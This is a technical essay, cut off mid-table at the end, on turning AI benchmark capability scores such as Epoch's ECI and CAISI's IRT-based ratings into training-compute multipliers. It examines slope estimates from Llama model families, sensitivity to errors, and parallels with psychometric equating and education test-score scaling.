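The method uses whole-benchmark scores because question-level results aren't available for many benchmarks. This allows it to cover a wider range of tests, but it throws away information. For example, MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, becomes a single number for each model. The weight given to each benchmark also becomes somewhat arbitrary, because splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would make it count about twice as much, even though no model had answered any new questions.

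The difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

The overall trend depends little on which benchmarks are used. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The median estimate of progress among leading models was 0.54 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were included, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark as the anchor also made little difference.

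The spacing between models is less certain because it depends on the shape of the curve. When the researchers replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted just as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. But on the straight line, raising a score from 80% to 90% takes the same advance in capability as raising it from 50% to 60%, while on the S-curve it takes twice the advance.

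Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis (2026) disagrees, arguing in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, in the way that degrees Celsius do for heat. The straight-line test supports him, since the data don't favour one spacing over the other. His objection need not rule out compute multipliers, because they require only that a reference family's scores rise in a known way with compute.

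According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current ECI uses 41 benchmarks and keeps the same formula. The main change is that Epoch now estimates the unknowns with a Bayesian method, which gives each one a distribution of plausible values and their probabilities instead of a single best value. A model's published ECI is the mean of its distribution, and the 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

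The new version also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks count for less, and it assumes that scores vary less near 0% and 100%. For example, if a benchmark's scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, they vary by 6 around an expected 90%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The fit uses no information about release dates, developers or training compute.

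The fit now sets the scale by requiring the benchmark difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to multiply to one, rather than by using a single benchmark. Epoch then rescales and shifts the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

These two models also allow a rough conversion from the older scale, where they scored 1.81 and 2.65. That gap of 0.84 units equals 20 ECI points, so one unit equals about 24 points. GPT-4's older score of 1.60 converts to an ECI of about 125. In the ECI data that Epoch AI used in an analysis of 1 September 2026, GPT-4 scored 126.2, which is close considering how many models and results Epoch had added in between.

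The error bars in the same data vary. Epoch computed them by refitting the index to 500 random resamples of the data, an older approach than the Bayesian one.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | none |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 147.5 to 151.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 62.9 | 46.7 to 77.7 |

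Epoch AI defines Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as 130 and GPT-5's as 150, so neither has an interval. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two, so models far from both tend to have wide intervals. Small models also have fewer benchmark results. Epoch says in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it tends to prioritise tests of leading models. This is a drawback for compute multipliers, because a reference family consists largely of small models.

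The intervals for two models also don't show how uncertain the gap between them is. Both scores depend on many of the same benchmark difficulties, so their errors are likely to be correlated. A better approach is to calculate the gap in each of the 500 refits and see how much it varies.

### CAISI's scale for individual tasks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency NIST, fits the simpler formula, without slopes, to individual tasks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

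A model fitted to results on individual tasks can distinguish an AI that solves hard tasks from one that solves the same number of easy ones. It can also estimate an AI's score on a full benchmark from its results on some of the tasks. CAISI estimated in this way that DeepSeek V4 Pro would score 32% on a set of 285 cybersecurity challenges, using its results on a subset.

CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. This prevents benchmarks with many tasks from dominating the results. If every task counted equally, the 285 cybersecurity challenges would carry more than nine times the weight of a mathematics test with 30 problems. Under CAISI's weighting, a benchmark that has a domain to itself counts three times as much as one that shares its domain with two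 others. Some of the arbitrariness that Ho and colleagues noticed remains, because splitting a benchmark in two would still increase its share of its domain, though not the domain's share of the total.

CAISI also controls the test conditions by setting the same limits on how much text each model can process and using the same software to run models on multi-step tasks. This isn't possible for results the ECI takes from outside sources.

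CAISI keeps results from benchmarks it no longer features so that it can compare new models with older ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists nine current benchmarks and six historical ones. Many of the current benchmarks would be too hard to distinguish older models from one another, and the historical ones are too easy to distinguish new models. Models in between can connect the two sets, as Q and R did in the small example.

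The weak point is that CAISI has only 35 models and far more tasks, whereas educational tests usually have many more students than questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested IRT on this kind of data by simulating 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. They found that classical estimation methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, and that faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question difficulties when there were few models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed. CAISI's version should be easier to estimate than one with slopes because it has only one unknown for each task. How much these problems affect CAISI's results also depends on its estimation method, and CAISI said in May that it would publish a fuller account of its approach.

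### Fourteen times the odds isn't fourteen times the compute

CAISI reports abilities in points, on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. A gap of 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. (Its May evaluation describes 200 points as a threefold difference, which is the same scale with the square root of ten rounded down.) To turn a gap in points into a ratio of odds:

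odds ratio = 10^(gap / 400)

CAISI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. The 460-point gap corresponds to an odds ratio of 10^1.15, or about 14. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is plus or minus about 40 points, which puts the odds ratio between about 11 and 18.

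Fourteen times the odds doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is 14 times as likely to solve a task. The difference in probability depends on how hard the task is:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

It also doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is worth 14 times the training compute. CAISI's fit uses only results on tasks, and nothing in it relates points to compute. Given the rate at which a reference family gains points, the multiplier would be:

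compute multiplier = 10^(gap / points gained per tenfold increase in compute)

The answer depends heavily on that rate, as three invented values show. If the family gained 200 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 460-point gap would be worth about 200 times the compute. At 800 points, it would be worth about 3.8 times. The multiplier would be 14 only if the family gained exactly 400 points, so that ten times the compute always brought ten times the odds, and nothing in the IRT formula makes that rate likely.

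The odds ratio implied by a gap in ECI points depends on the benchmark, because each benchmark has its own slope. With the slopes in Epoch's example, the 9.4-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro corresponds to an odds ratio of about 7 on ARC-AGI but only 2 on WeirdML.

ECI points can't be converted to CAISI points at a fixed rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is 61% of the way up from DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5.5 on the ECI, but 43% of the way on CAISI's scale. The two scales use different tests, weights and formulas, so converting a gap in points into a compute multiplier requires a rate of points per tenfold increase in compute from the same scale as the gap.

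## Turning a capability gap into a compute ratio

The missing rate is the slope of capability against training compute. Ho and colleagues assume that, among models that share a recipe, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

C = k log F + b

C is the capability score, F is training compute in FLOP and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k is how much C rises for each unit increase in log F. The constant b reflects the quality of the recipe, so a better recipe shifts the line up.

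Solving for F turns any model's score into its effective compute:

F = exp((C − b) / k)

Dividing one model's effective compute by another's cancels b and leaves the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = exp(ΔC / k)

where ΔC is the gap in capability. With a slope of 0.20, a gap of 0.46 gives a multiplier of 10, and a gap of 0.92 gives 100.

The formula doesn't include the compute that either developer used, so it works even when they don't disclose it. But it does require the reference family's line to have a constant slope between the weaker model's score and the stronger one's.

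### Estimating the slope

Ho and colleagues looked for model families whose members share algorithms and data. They left out distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of another model, because the compute of the final training run doesn't fully account for their ability. That left three families with enough data, all from Meta, with four models each. They fitted a line to each family and averaged the slopes.

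| Family | Slope k | Capability gap worth ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 |

The low slope for Llama 3.1 is hard to explain. Distillation would flatten the line, because a small model that learns from a large one scores higher than its own compute would suggest, but as far as Ho and colleagues know, Meta didn't distil the smaller Llama 3.1 models. They trust this estimate less than the other two, but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they added back the distilled models they had excluded, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 became a fourth family, with a slope of 0.15, and the average changed only slightly, to 0.1625.

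### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

The gap between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65) is 1.05 units. At the average slope, the multiplier is exp(1.05 / 0.168), or about 520. The Llama 2 slope gives 190 and the Llama 3.1 slope gives 6,300. Two smaller gaps between OpenAI models are much less sensitive to the choice:

| Models | Gap | k = 0.20 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.12 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
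| o3 to GPT-5 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 0.56 | 16 | 28 | 106 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 1.05 | 190 | 520 | 6,300 | 33 |

The slope has this effect because it is in the exponent. The logarithm of the multiplier is ΔC / k, so a small percentage error in k changes the logarithm by roughly the same percentage, which changes the multiplier by a large factor when the logarithm is large. If the true slope were 10% above or below 0.168, the multiplier from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be 290 or 1,040, while the one from o3 to GPT-5 would be 2.1 or 2.5. Even rounding matters, because a slope published as 0.12 could be anywhere from 0.115 to 0.125, and those limits give multipliers of 9,200 and 4,400 for the largest gap.

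The multiplier also depends on how a researcher combines the three families. Averaging the slopes gives 520. Calculating a multiplier from each family and taking the geometric mean gives about 740. Leaving out Llama 3.1 gives 250. All three choices are defensible, so "a few hundred times the compute" is about as precise as the Llama data allow, and a few thousand remains possible.

Unlike errors in the slope, errors in the capability scores change the multiplier by the same factor whether the gap is large or small. An error of 0.05 units in the gap changes it by a factor of about 1.35. For two models of similar ability, this can matter more than uncertainty in the slope. An error of 0.05 either way puts the multiplier from o3 to GPT-5 between 1.7 and 3.1, which is about as wide as the range from the three families' slopes.

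The 520 is a ratio of effective compute, so OpenAI may have used far less than 520 times as much physical compute for GPT-5 as for GPT-4. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 took around a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and performed similarly.

### What a point on the ECI is worth

The same slopes can put a price on ECI points. The conversion below is a derivation from published numbers and not one of Epoch's own estimates. The two models that Epoch AI uses as anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, make one unit of the older scale worth about 23.8 points. A tenfold increase in compute adds k × 2.303 units, which gives

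ECI points per tenfold increase in compute = 23.8 × 2.303 × k

At the average slope, this comes to 9.2 points. The Llama 2 slope gives 11.0.

Epoch AI has added models and benchmarks since Ho and colleagues fitted their slopes, so the slopes need checking against newer scores. The ECI data that Epoch AI used in September 2026 include the Llama models but not their training compute. Meta has published each model's parameter count and number of training tokens, and six times the product of the two gives a rough estimate of its training compute. The right-hand column shows the slopes from fitting a line to each family's scores and compute.

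| Family | Points per tenfold compute, older slopes | Points per tenfold compute, September 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 9.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Average | 9.2 | 11.0 |

The newer slopes are all somewhat steeper, and Llama 3.1 is still the outlier. Ten times the compute therefore adds roughly 9 to 11 points on average.

That difference changes the multiplier in the main example from about 520 to 150. GPT-4 scores 126.2 in the September data, 23.8 points below GPT-5, and the slope is 11.0 points per tenfold increase in compute. The lower multiplier is better for anyone using the September scores, because its gap and slope come from the same fit. But it is no more certain, and GPT-4's 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1 would allow multipliers from about 65 to 460 even if the slope were exact.

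The estimated compute ratio varies less when two models have similar scores. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, five points correspond to about three times the compute. The slopes for individual model families in the table give ratios from 2.5 to 5.7. GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's highest-ranked model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index.

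Both scores have to come from the same edition of the index. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points, not 169, when Lee compared it with its rivals in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Three points are worth about a factor of two, so comparing an old score for one model with a new score for another could double or halve the multiplier. Epoch also changed its statistical method that autumn, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the report on the change to 4 November. The points-per-tenfold rates above predate the change and would need refitting.

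The threefold figure also relies on a long extrapolation. The strongest model in the three Llama families, Llama 3.1-405B, scored 129 in September, 45 points below Fable 5.2. Reaching Fable 5.2's score along the line would take 13,000 to 78,000 times the compute that Meta used for the 405B model. Nobody has trained a Llama model anywhere near that scale, so it is unknown whether the line stays straight that far.

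In the Llama 3.1 scores, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute appears to shrink as models get larger. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added 10.1 points, a rate of 10.8 per tenfold increase in compute. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion added only 3.5 points, a rate of about 4.5. At that second rate, a five-point gap would be worth 13 times the compute instead of three. The slowdown may be noise, since the 8B model's 90% interval is 17 points wide, but if it is real, multipliers between today's leading models would be too low.

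### A slope from all models at once

Three families of four models are thin evidence. Fitting one line through every model with known or estimated training compute uses more data, and Ho and colleagues got a slope of 0.22 this way, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.24. At that slope, the capability gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is equivalent to about a 120-fold increase in training compute.

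The interval is narrow, but Ho and colleagues expect the estimate to be too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the slope of a line through all of them includes improvement from recipes as well as compute. Suppose a 2025 model uses ten times the compute of a 2023 model and scores 0.6 units higher, with 0.4 units coming from compute and 0.2 from a better recipe. The line through the two models rises by 0.6 units per tenfold increase in compute, which overstates the effect of compute by 50%. Every multiplier calculated from that slope is too low.

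One response is to add release date to the regression, so that progress over time is no longer attributed to compute. Ho and colleagues also ran this version, and the yearly efficiency gain they report from it implies a slope of about 0.12, little more than half of 0.22. They warn that compute and release date rise together so closely that the data can't reliably separate their effects.

Errors in the compute estimates bias a pooled slope the other way, by flattening it. For many commercial models, outsiders have to guess training compute from indirect evidence, and a guess can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Overestimates are more common among the models with the highest estimates. Because a model's score depends on the compute it was actually trained with, these overestimated models score too low for their estimated compute. At the low end, underestimates are more common, and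 they make scores look too high for the estimated compute.

Statisticians have a standard formula for this effect, for errors unrelated to the true values:

measured slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of true log compute across the models, and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose the standard deviation is a factor of 10 for the true values and about a factor of 3 for the errors. On a base-10 logarithmic scale these are 1 and 0.5, so V is 1, E is 0.25, and the measured slope is 80% of the true one. A true slope of 0.20 would be measured as 0.16, which would raise the estimated GPT-4 to GPT-5 multiplier from 190 to 710.

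The distortion is greater when the models are close together in compute. If the errors are the same but the true standard deviation of compute is only a factor of 3, the measured slope falls to half the true slope and the multiplier rises to 36,000. Restricting the data to recent leading models, to avoid mixing old and new recipes, may cause this problem.

This problem mostly doesn't affect the Llama slopes, because Meta publishes the figures needed to calculate compute. An error that changes the compute of every model in a family by the same factor also leaves the slope unchanged, since it only shifts the line sideways. In a pooled fit, though, better recipes raise the slope and errors in compute lower it, both by unknown amounts. Ho and colleagues' pooled slope exceeds their family average, which suggests that better recipes have the larger effect in their data.

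### Compute in one family's currency

Averaging the Llama slopes makes sense if every recipe has the same true slope and the differences are noise. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) allows each family its own slope. It introduced the observational approach, which builds scaling laws from published models instead of training new ones.

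Ruan and colleagues collected scores on general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills for 77 models from 21 families. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first combination is close to an overall average and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together account for about 97%. Within each family, the first combination rises linearly with log compute, and the line explains more than 90% of its variation. Most families have only three to five models, though, and a line through so few points usually fits well.

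For a family f, their equation is

S ≈ θ log F + ν

where S is the capability measure, and the slope θ and the height ν both belong to that family. Solving it for F turns any model's S into the compute that family f would have needed. With Llama 2 as the reference, for example, the answer is in Llama-2-equivalent FLOP. The model in question needn't have a known training compute, as long as it has taken the same benchmarks.

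On this view, 190 and 6,300 could both be correct multipliers between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the first in Llama 2 compute and the second in Llama 3.1 compute. If the Llama 3.1 recipe really gains less from each tenfold increase in compute, a developer using it would need the larger factor, and the average slope of 0.168 would describe a recipe that nobody has used. If the difference in slopes is noise, the average is the best estimate available. Four models per family are too few to tell which is true, so a multiplier should be reported with its reference family.

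In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) take a position between the two, in which all families share the same slopes and only the starting level varies. One model is then enough to place a new family, whereas Ruan and colleagues' equation needs at least two. *Sloth* uses data from 30 families and 12 benchmarks. On held-out families, its formula had errors similar to or lower than those of a rival formula that also used size and tokens.

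Sloth (short for "skills scaling laws") gives each model several scores, for skills such as reasoning and following instructions. Each skill has its own slopes, so the compute multiplier between two models can be quite different for reasoning than for following instructions.

Sloth also treats the number of parameters and the number of training tokens as separate inputs, so total compute alone no longer determines the result. In an invented example where a skill rises by 0.24 for each unit of log parameters and by 0.10 for each unit of log tokens, the gain from ten times the compute depends on how the increase is split between parameters and tokens.

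| How the family spends extra compute | Gain from ten times the compute | Multiplier for a gap of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All on parameters | 0.55 | 79 |
| Equally on both | 0.39 | 480 |
| All on tokens | 0.23 | 36,000 |

Sloth's actual formula also includes a term that makes the benefit of extra parameters depend on the number of tokens. When that term matters, even a fixed rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens gives a curve instead of a straight line, so the slope depends on the scale.

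Meta trained all the Llama 2 models on about 2 trillion tokens and all the Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion, so within each family the extra compute went almost entirely into parameters. The smallest models were trained on far more text than would make the best use of their compute, while the largest were closer to an efficient balance of parameters and text. The larger models therefore had more compute and also used it more efficiently. That probably makes the Llama slopes steeper than they would be in an efficiently scaled family, and the resulting multipliers too low.

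### The best scores at each level of compute

A reference curve can also come from models that don't form a family. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of downloadable models, most of them fine-tuned by different developers from a shared base model. They asked how well the best of these models perform at each level of compute, counting only the compute used in the base model's main training run.

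Each of six benchmarks has its own S-shaped curve of score against compute, fitted so that about 98% of models should fall on or below it. Using the 98th percentile instead of the highest score keeps a few outliers from determining the curve. At 1e24 FLOP, the curves reach 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions; 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems; and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

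Reading the curve in reverse gives an effective compute for any score below its ceiling. A model that gets 54% on the mathematics problems has an effective compute of 1e24 FLOP by this standard, however much its developer used. The curve reflects the best current practice, so a typical developer would need more compute than it indicates. The method works on one benchmark at a time and needs no common capability scale, but two benchmarks may give different multipliers for the same pair of models.

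Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves hold over time by fitting them to one period's models and checking them against the next period's, from mid-2024 to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This margin is loose, because a curve could pass with 4% of models above it, twice the intended share. Accounting for compute reduced the average error across all six benchmarks only moderately, from 3.6 percentage points for a flat line to 2.2. A stronger result is that all the curves except the one for mathematics also held for about 2,400 more models released up to March 2026.

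The mathematics curve kept rising, mostly at the high-compute end. The same score therefore corresponds to less compute over time, so a multiplier from this curve needs a date. This uneven rise also made the curve steeper, so a given score gap tends to give a smaller multiplier than before.

Errors in compute estimates can also distort these curves. If someone underestimates the compute of a very good model, it appears to achieve a high score with little compute and raises the low-compute end of the curve. A percentile this high depends on a small number of models, so a few such errors can noticeably flatten the curve.

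Zhang and colleagues also repeated Ruan and colleagues' analysis of combined scores. Three combinations again explained nearly all the variation, about 95%, but only the first rose clearly with compute, whereas Ruan and colleagues had found that the second and third generally did too. Ruan and colleagues compared base models within families, while Zhang and colleagues compared the best fine-tuned models from many families, where differences in later training could hide the pattern. If the newer result is right, compute is a reasonable unit for overall ability but a poor one for the particular strengths that distinguish models.

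## Conditions a valid conversion has to meet

Testing organisations have been converting scores between tests for about a century, and they set strict conditions for treating the results as interchangeable. During the First World War, the US Army wrote several versions of its recruitment test, the Army Alpha, to prevent cheating, and had to check that they were equally hard. The SAT, a US college admissions test, has the same problem today, because a score of 600 should mean the same thing on every version. Converting benchmark scores into effective compute is harder, because the collection of benchmarks keeps changing and the result isn't a test score.

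### When two scores are interchangeable

Equating adjusts the scores on one version of a test so that they can replace scores on another. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives six requirements, which draw on earlier work by Lord, Dorans, Holland, Kolen, Brennan and other specialists in educational testing:

1. Both versions measure the same construct, meaning the same ability or body of knowledge.
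2. People take both versions under the same conditions, including time limits and permitted aids.
3. Both versions have high and equal reliability, so chance affects the scores on each by the same small amount.
4. Test-takers at every level of ability have no reason to prefer one version. Psychometricians call this equity.
5. The conversion comes out the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data.
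6. Converting a score to the other version and back returns the original score.

The reliability requirement is less obvious than the others. Suppose a candidate knows 60% of the material and needs 70% to pass. The chance of passing is under 3% on a 100-question test but 38% on a 10-question test. A weak candidate is therefore better off taking the short test, even if its questions are no easier. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) gives the same advice to candidates who expect to do badly and are willing to gamble.

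The requirements are almost impossible to meet if taken literally. Lord's equity theorem of 1980 holds that observed scores can be equated only if both versions of a test are perfectly reliable or strictly parallel, and strictly parallel versions don't need equating. But van der Linden, in *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited*, finds that if the problem is relaxed slightly, equating is always possible when two versions measure the same ability. Moses calls the requirements aspirational, so it makes sense to ask how far a link falls short of each one.

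### Weaker links between tests

Calibration connects tests that cover the same subject but differ in length, difficulty or reliability. The National Research Council's examples are a short screening test and its full version, and tests for different school grades. Calibration is usually done with item response theory (IRT). Moses avoids the word "calibration" because it can mean either fitting an IRT model or vertical scaling, which places tests for successive grades on one scale.

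A concordance matches scores on two similar but distinct tests, usually by finding the scores that have the same percentile among people who took both. The best-known example links the SAT and the ACT, two US admissions tests. Mathematics makes up 25% of the ACT's summed score but 50% of the SAT's combined verbal and mathematics score, which is largely why the concordance differs between men and women and between ethnic groups.

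Projection predicts a score on one test from a score on another, and the prediction works in only one direction. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.8. A student who scores 2 standard deviations above average on the first is predicted to score 1.6 above on the second. But a student who scores 1.6 above on the second is predicted to score only 1.28 above on the first, because each predicted score is closer to the average than the score it is based on.

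People often use concordances as predictions too, which works only if the tests are closely related. Moses describes a rule from Dorans that the correlation should be at least 0.866, where knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. When Virginia changed its school tests in 1997, the old and new eighth-grade mathematics tests had a correlation of 0.81, which cuts the uncertainty by 41%. According to the National Research Council, the link predicted statewide results well, but the results for districts varied substantially.

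### What kind of link the compute conversion is

A compute conversion combines two links. One places benchmarks on a capability scale, and the other turns capability into compute.

Placing benchmarks on a scale is a form of calibration. Lewis compares the ECI to vertical scaling, because both join easy tests to hard ones across a wide range of ability. On many vertical scales used in schools in the 1980s, the spread of scores shrank in higher grades, which made weaker students seem to be catching up. Moses says nobody definitively established why the spread shrank, although later scales have generally avoided the problem. If an AI capability scale were similarly compressed at the top, extra compute would seem to add less to the largest models. This is another possible explanation for the slowdown in Meta's Llama 3.1 scores.

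The National Research Council concluded in 1999 that a single scale for all the commercial and state school tests then in use wasn't feasible. Its committee concentrated on fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics, which cover far less ground than the benchmarks in the ECI. The conclusion doesn't rule out a capability index for AI models, because the committee was judging scores for individual children, who can't take the dozens of tests that evaluators can run on one model to get a better link.

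To convert capability into compute, researchers fit a line that predicts a family's scores from its training compute, then solve it for compute. Fitting a line that predicts compute from scores would give a different answer. If compute explains 90% of the variation in a family's scores, a gap equivalent to a 100-fold difference in compute by the first method is equivalent to only a 63-fold difference by the second (100 to the power 0.9). The first method suits the Llama families better, because their compute figures are fairly accurate and most of the noise is in the scores.

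This link fails the same-construct requirement because compute is an input to a model, not another measure of its ability. It also fails the equity requirement if a developer would do better under one selection of benchmarks than another, which is the case for developers whose models have uneven skills.

Small models' scores are also much less certain than those of leading models. Ho and colleagues keep a model's highest result on each benchmark, which biases scores upward, especially for models tested more often. If results vary by chance with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the better of two is on average 1.7 points above the model's true level, and the best of four is 3.1 points above.

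Just as every group should give the same conversion between tests, every reference family should give the same multiplier. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) introduced measures of how far a link varies between groups, based on the root-mean-square difference, and a similar calculation works for reference families. For the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the three Llama slopes give multipliers of 340, 190 and 6,300, while their average slope gives 520. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the root-mean-square difference from the average-slope result is 0.68, or a factor of 4.8. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each slope comes from only a few models, but the multiplier is equally uncertain whatever the cause.

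Links can also go out of date. The National Research Council describes how scores in Kentucky and North Carolina rose somewhat more on the states' own tests than on a national assessment, probably because teaching became more closely aligned with the state tests. A link made before this change would overstate how well students would do on the national assessment. AI developers have a similar incentive to optimise their models for benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI can overestimate models optimised for the benchmarks it uses.

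The compute conversion works in only one direction and is specific to a particular reference family. It can't make effective compute interchangeable with physical compute.

### Whether a point always means the same amount

Using a line with a constant slope also means assuming that capability scores form an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. Lewis denies that they do, because the spacing between scores comes from the S-shaped curve that researchers choose for the fit. Without the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

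The simpler IRT formula without slopes gives its units a fixed meaning in terms of odds. Lewis replies that this measures how well a model answers the questions, which needn't rise in step with the ability the questions are meant to test.

The choice of scale can greatly change the apparent size of an advance, even when it leaves the models in the same order. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Lewis cites time horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, but it is only about 1.3 doublings.

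Changes in the benchmarks can also be mistaken for changes in the models. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of the later ones test mathematics and multi-step reasoning, which newer models are especially good at. He suggests this shift could explain some of the apparent acceleration in AI progress in 2024, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

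Economists have had a similar dispute over test scores. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, give an invented example of a test of three skills that children learn in a fixed order:

| Skills mastered | None | First only | First two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 2 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| White children | 2 | 2 | 14 | 2 |

If each skill is worth one point, the gap between the groups' averages is 0.73 standard deviations. If the second skill is worth almost nothing, the gap disappears, because 16 children in each group have mastered at least one skill. If only the second skill matters, the gap is 1.20. All these scales put the children in the same order, and the test results can't show which scale is right.

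The same thing happens with real scores. In one dataset, the gap on a reading test grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade on the published scale. In the 2013 journal version, Bond and Lang report that plausible order-preserving changes to the scale reverse this growth.

One remedy for arbitrary test scales is to tie scores to an outcome that matters outside the test. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each score with the average amount of education that students with that score in that grade eventually completed. On this scale, the Black-white score gap grew rapidly in the early grades, but it was roughly constant after they corrected for measurement error. Converting capability to compute similarly replaces arbitrary points with a quantity that has meaning outside the test. Errors in the scores can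 still distort the result, as they did in the education study.

The closest relative of a compute multiplier is the "years of learning" measure in education research. An effect of 0.13 standard deviations means little to most readers, so analysts might describe it as 1.22 years of learning in one school year. RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) warns that this measure has major flaws. The calculation has the same form as the logarithm of a compute multiplier:

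extra years of learning = effect / typical growth in a year

log of compute multiplier = capability gap / slope k

Both results depend heavily on the denominator. Typical yearly growth in reading falls sharply as children get older, so the same effect can translate into very different amounts of time:

| School grades | Typical growth in a year (standard deviations) | Extra years of learning for an effect of 0.13 |
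|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten to 1 | 1.52 | 0.09 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 11 to 12 | 0.06 | 2.2 |

The growth figure in the bottom row has a margin of error of 0.11, so the true value could be zero. When RAND researchers applied several versions of the calculation to a real programme, the reading results for grades 10 and 11 included values as extreme as −276 years and +37 years. A compute multiplier is even more sensitive, because it uses the ratio as an exponent.

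### Why matching scores avoids the problem

The interval objection doesn't apply to every compute multiplier. Let R(F) be the score that the reference family reaches with compute F, and suppose it rises steadily with F. A model with score C has an effective compute F* that satisfies

R(F*) = C

Now rescale every score with a function h that preserves order, so a higher score always stays higher. The family's curve becomes h(R(F)), the model's score becomes h(C), and effective compute must satisfy

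h(R(F*)) = h(C)

Because h never gives two different scores the same value, this equation holds only when R(F*) = C. The effective compute is therefore unchanged, and so is the ratio between any two models' effective compute, provided both models score within the range that the family covers. Similarly, stretching the vertical axis of a graph doesn't change the horizontal distance between two points.

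In an invented example, a reference family scores 10, 20 and 30 at 1e23, 1e24 and 1e25 FLOP. Models P, Q and R score 20, 30 and 40. Squaring every score and dividing by 10 keeps the order but changes the family's scores to 10, 40 and 90, and the three models' scores to 40, 90 and 160.

| Comparison | Multiplier on original scale | Multiplier on squared scale |
|---|---|---|
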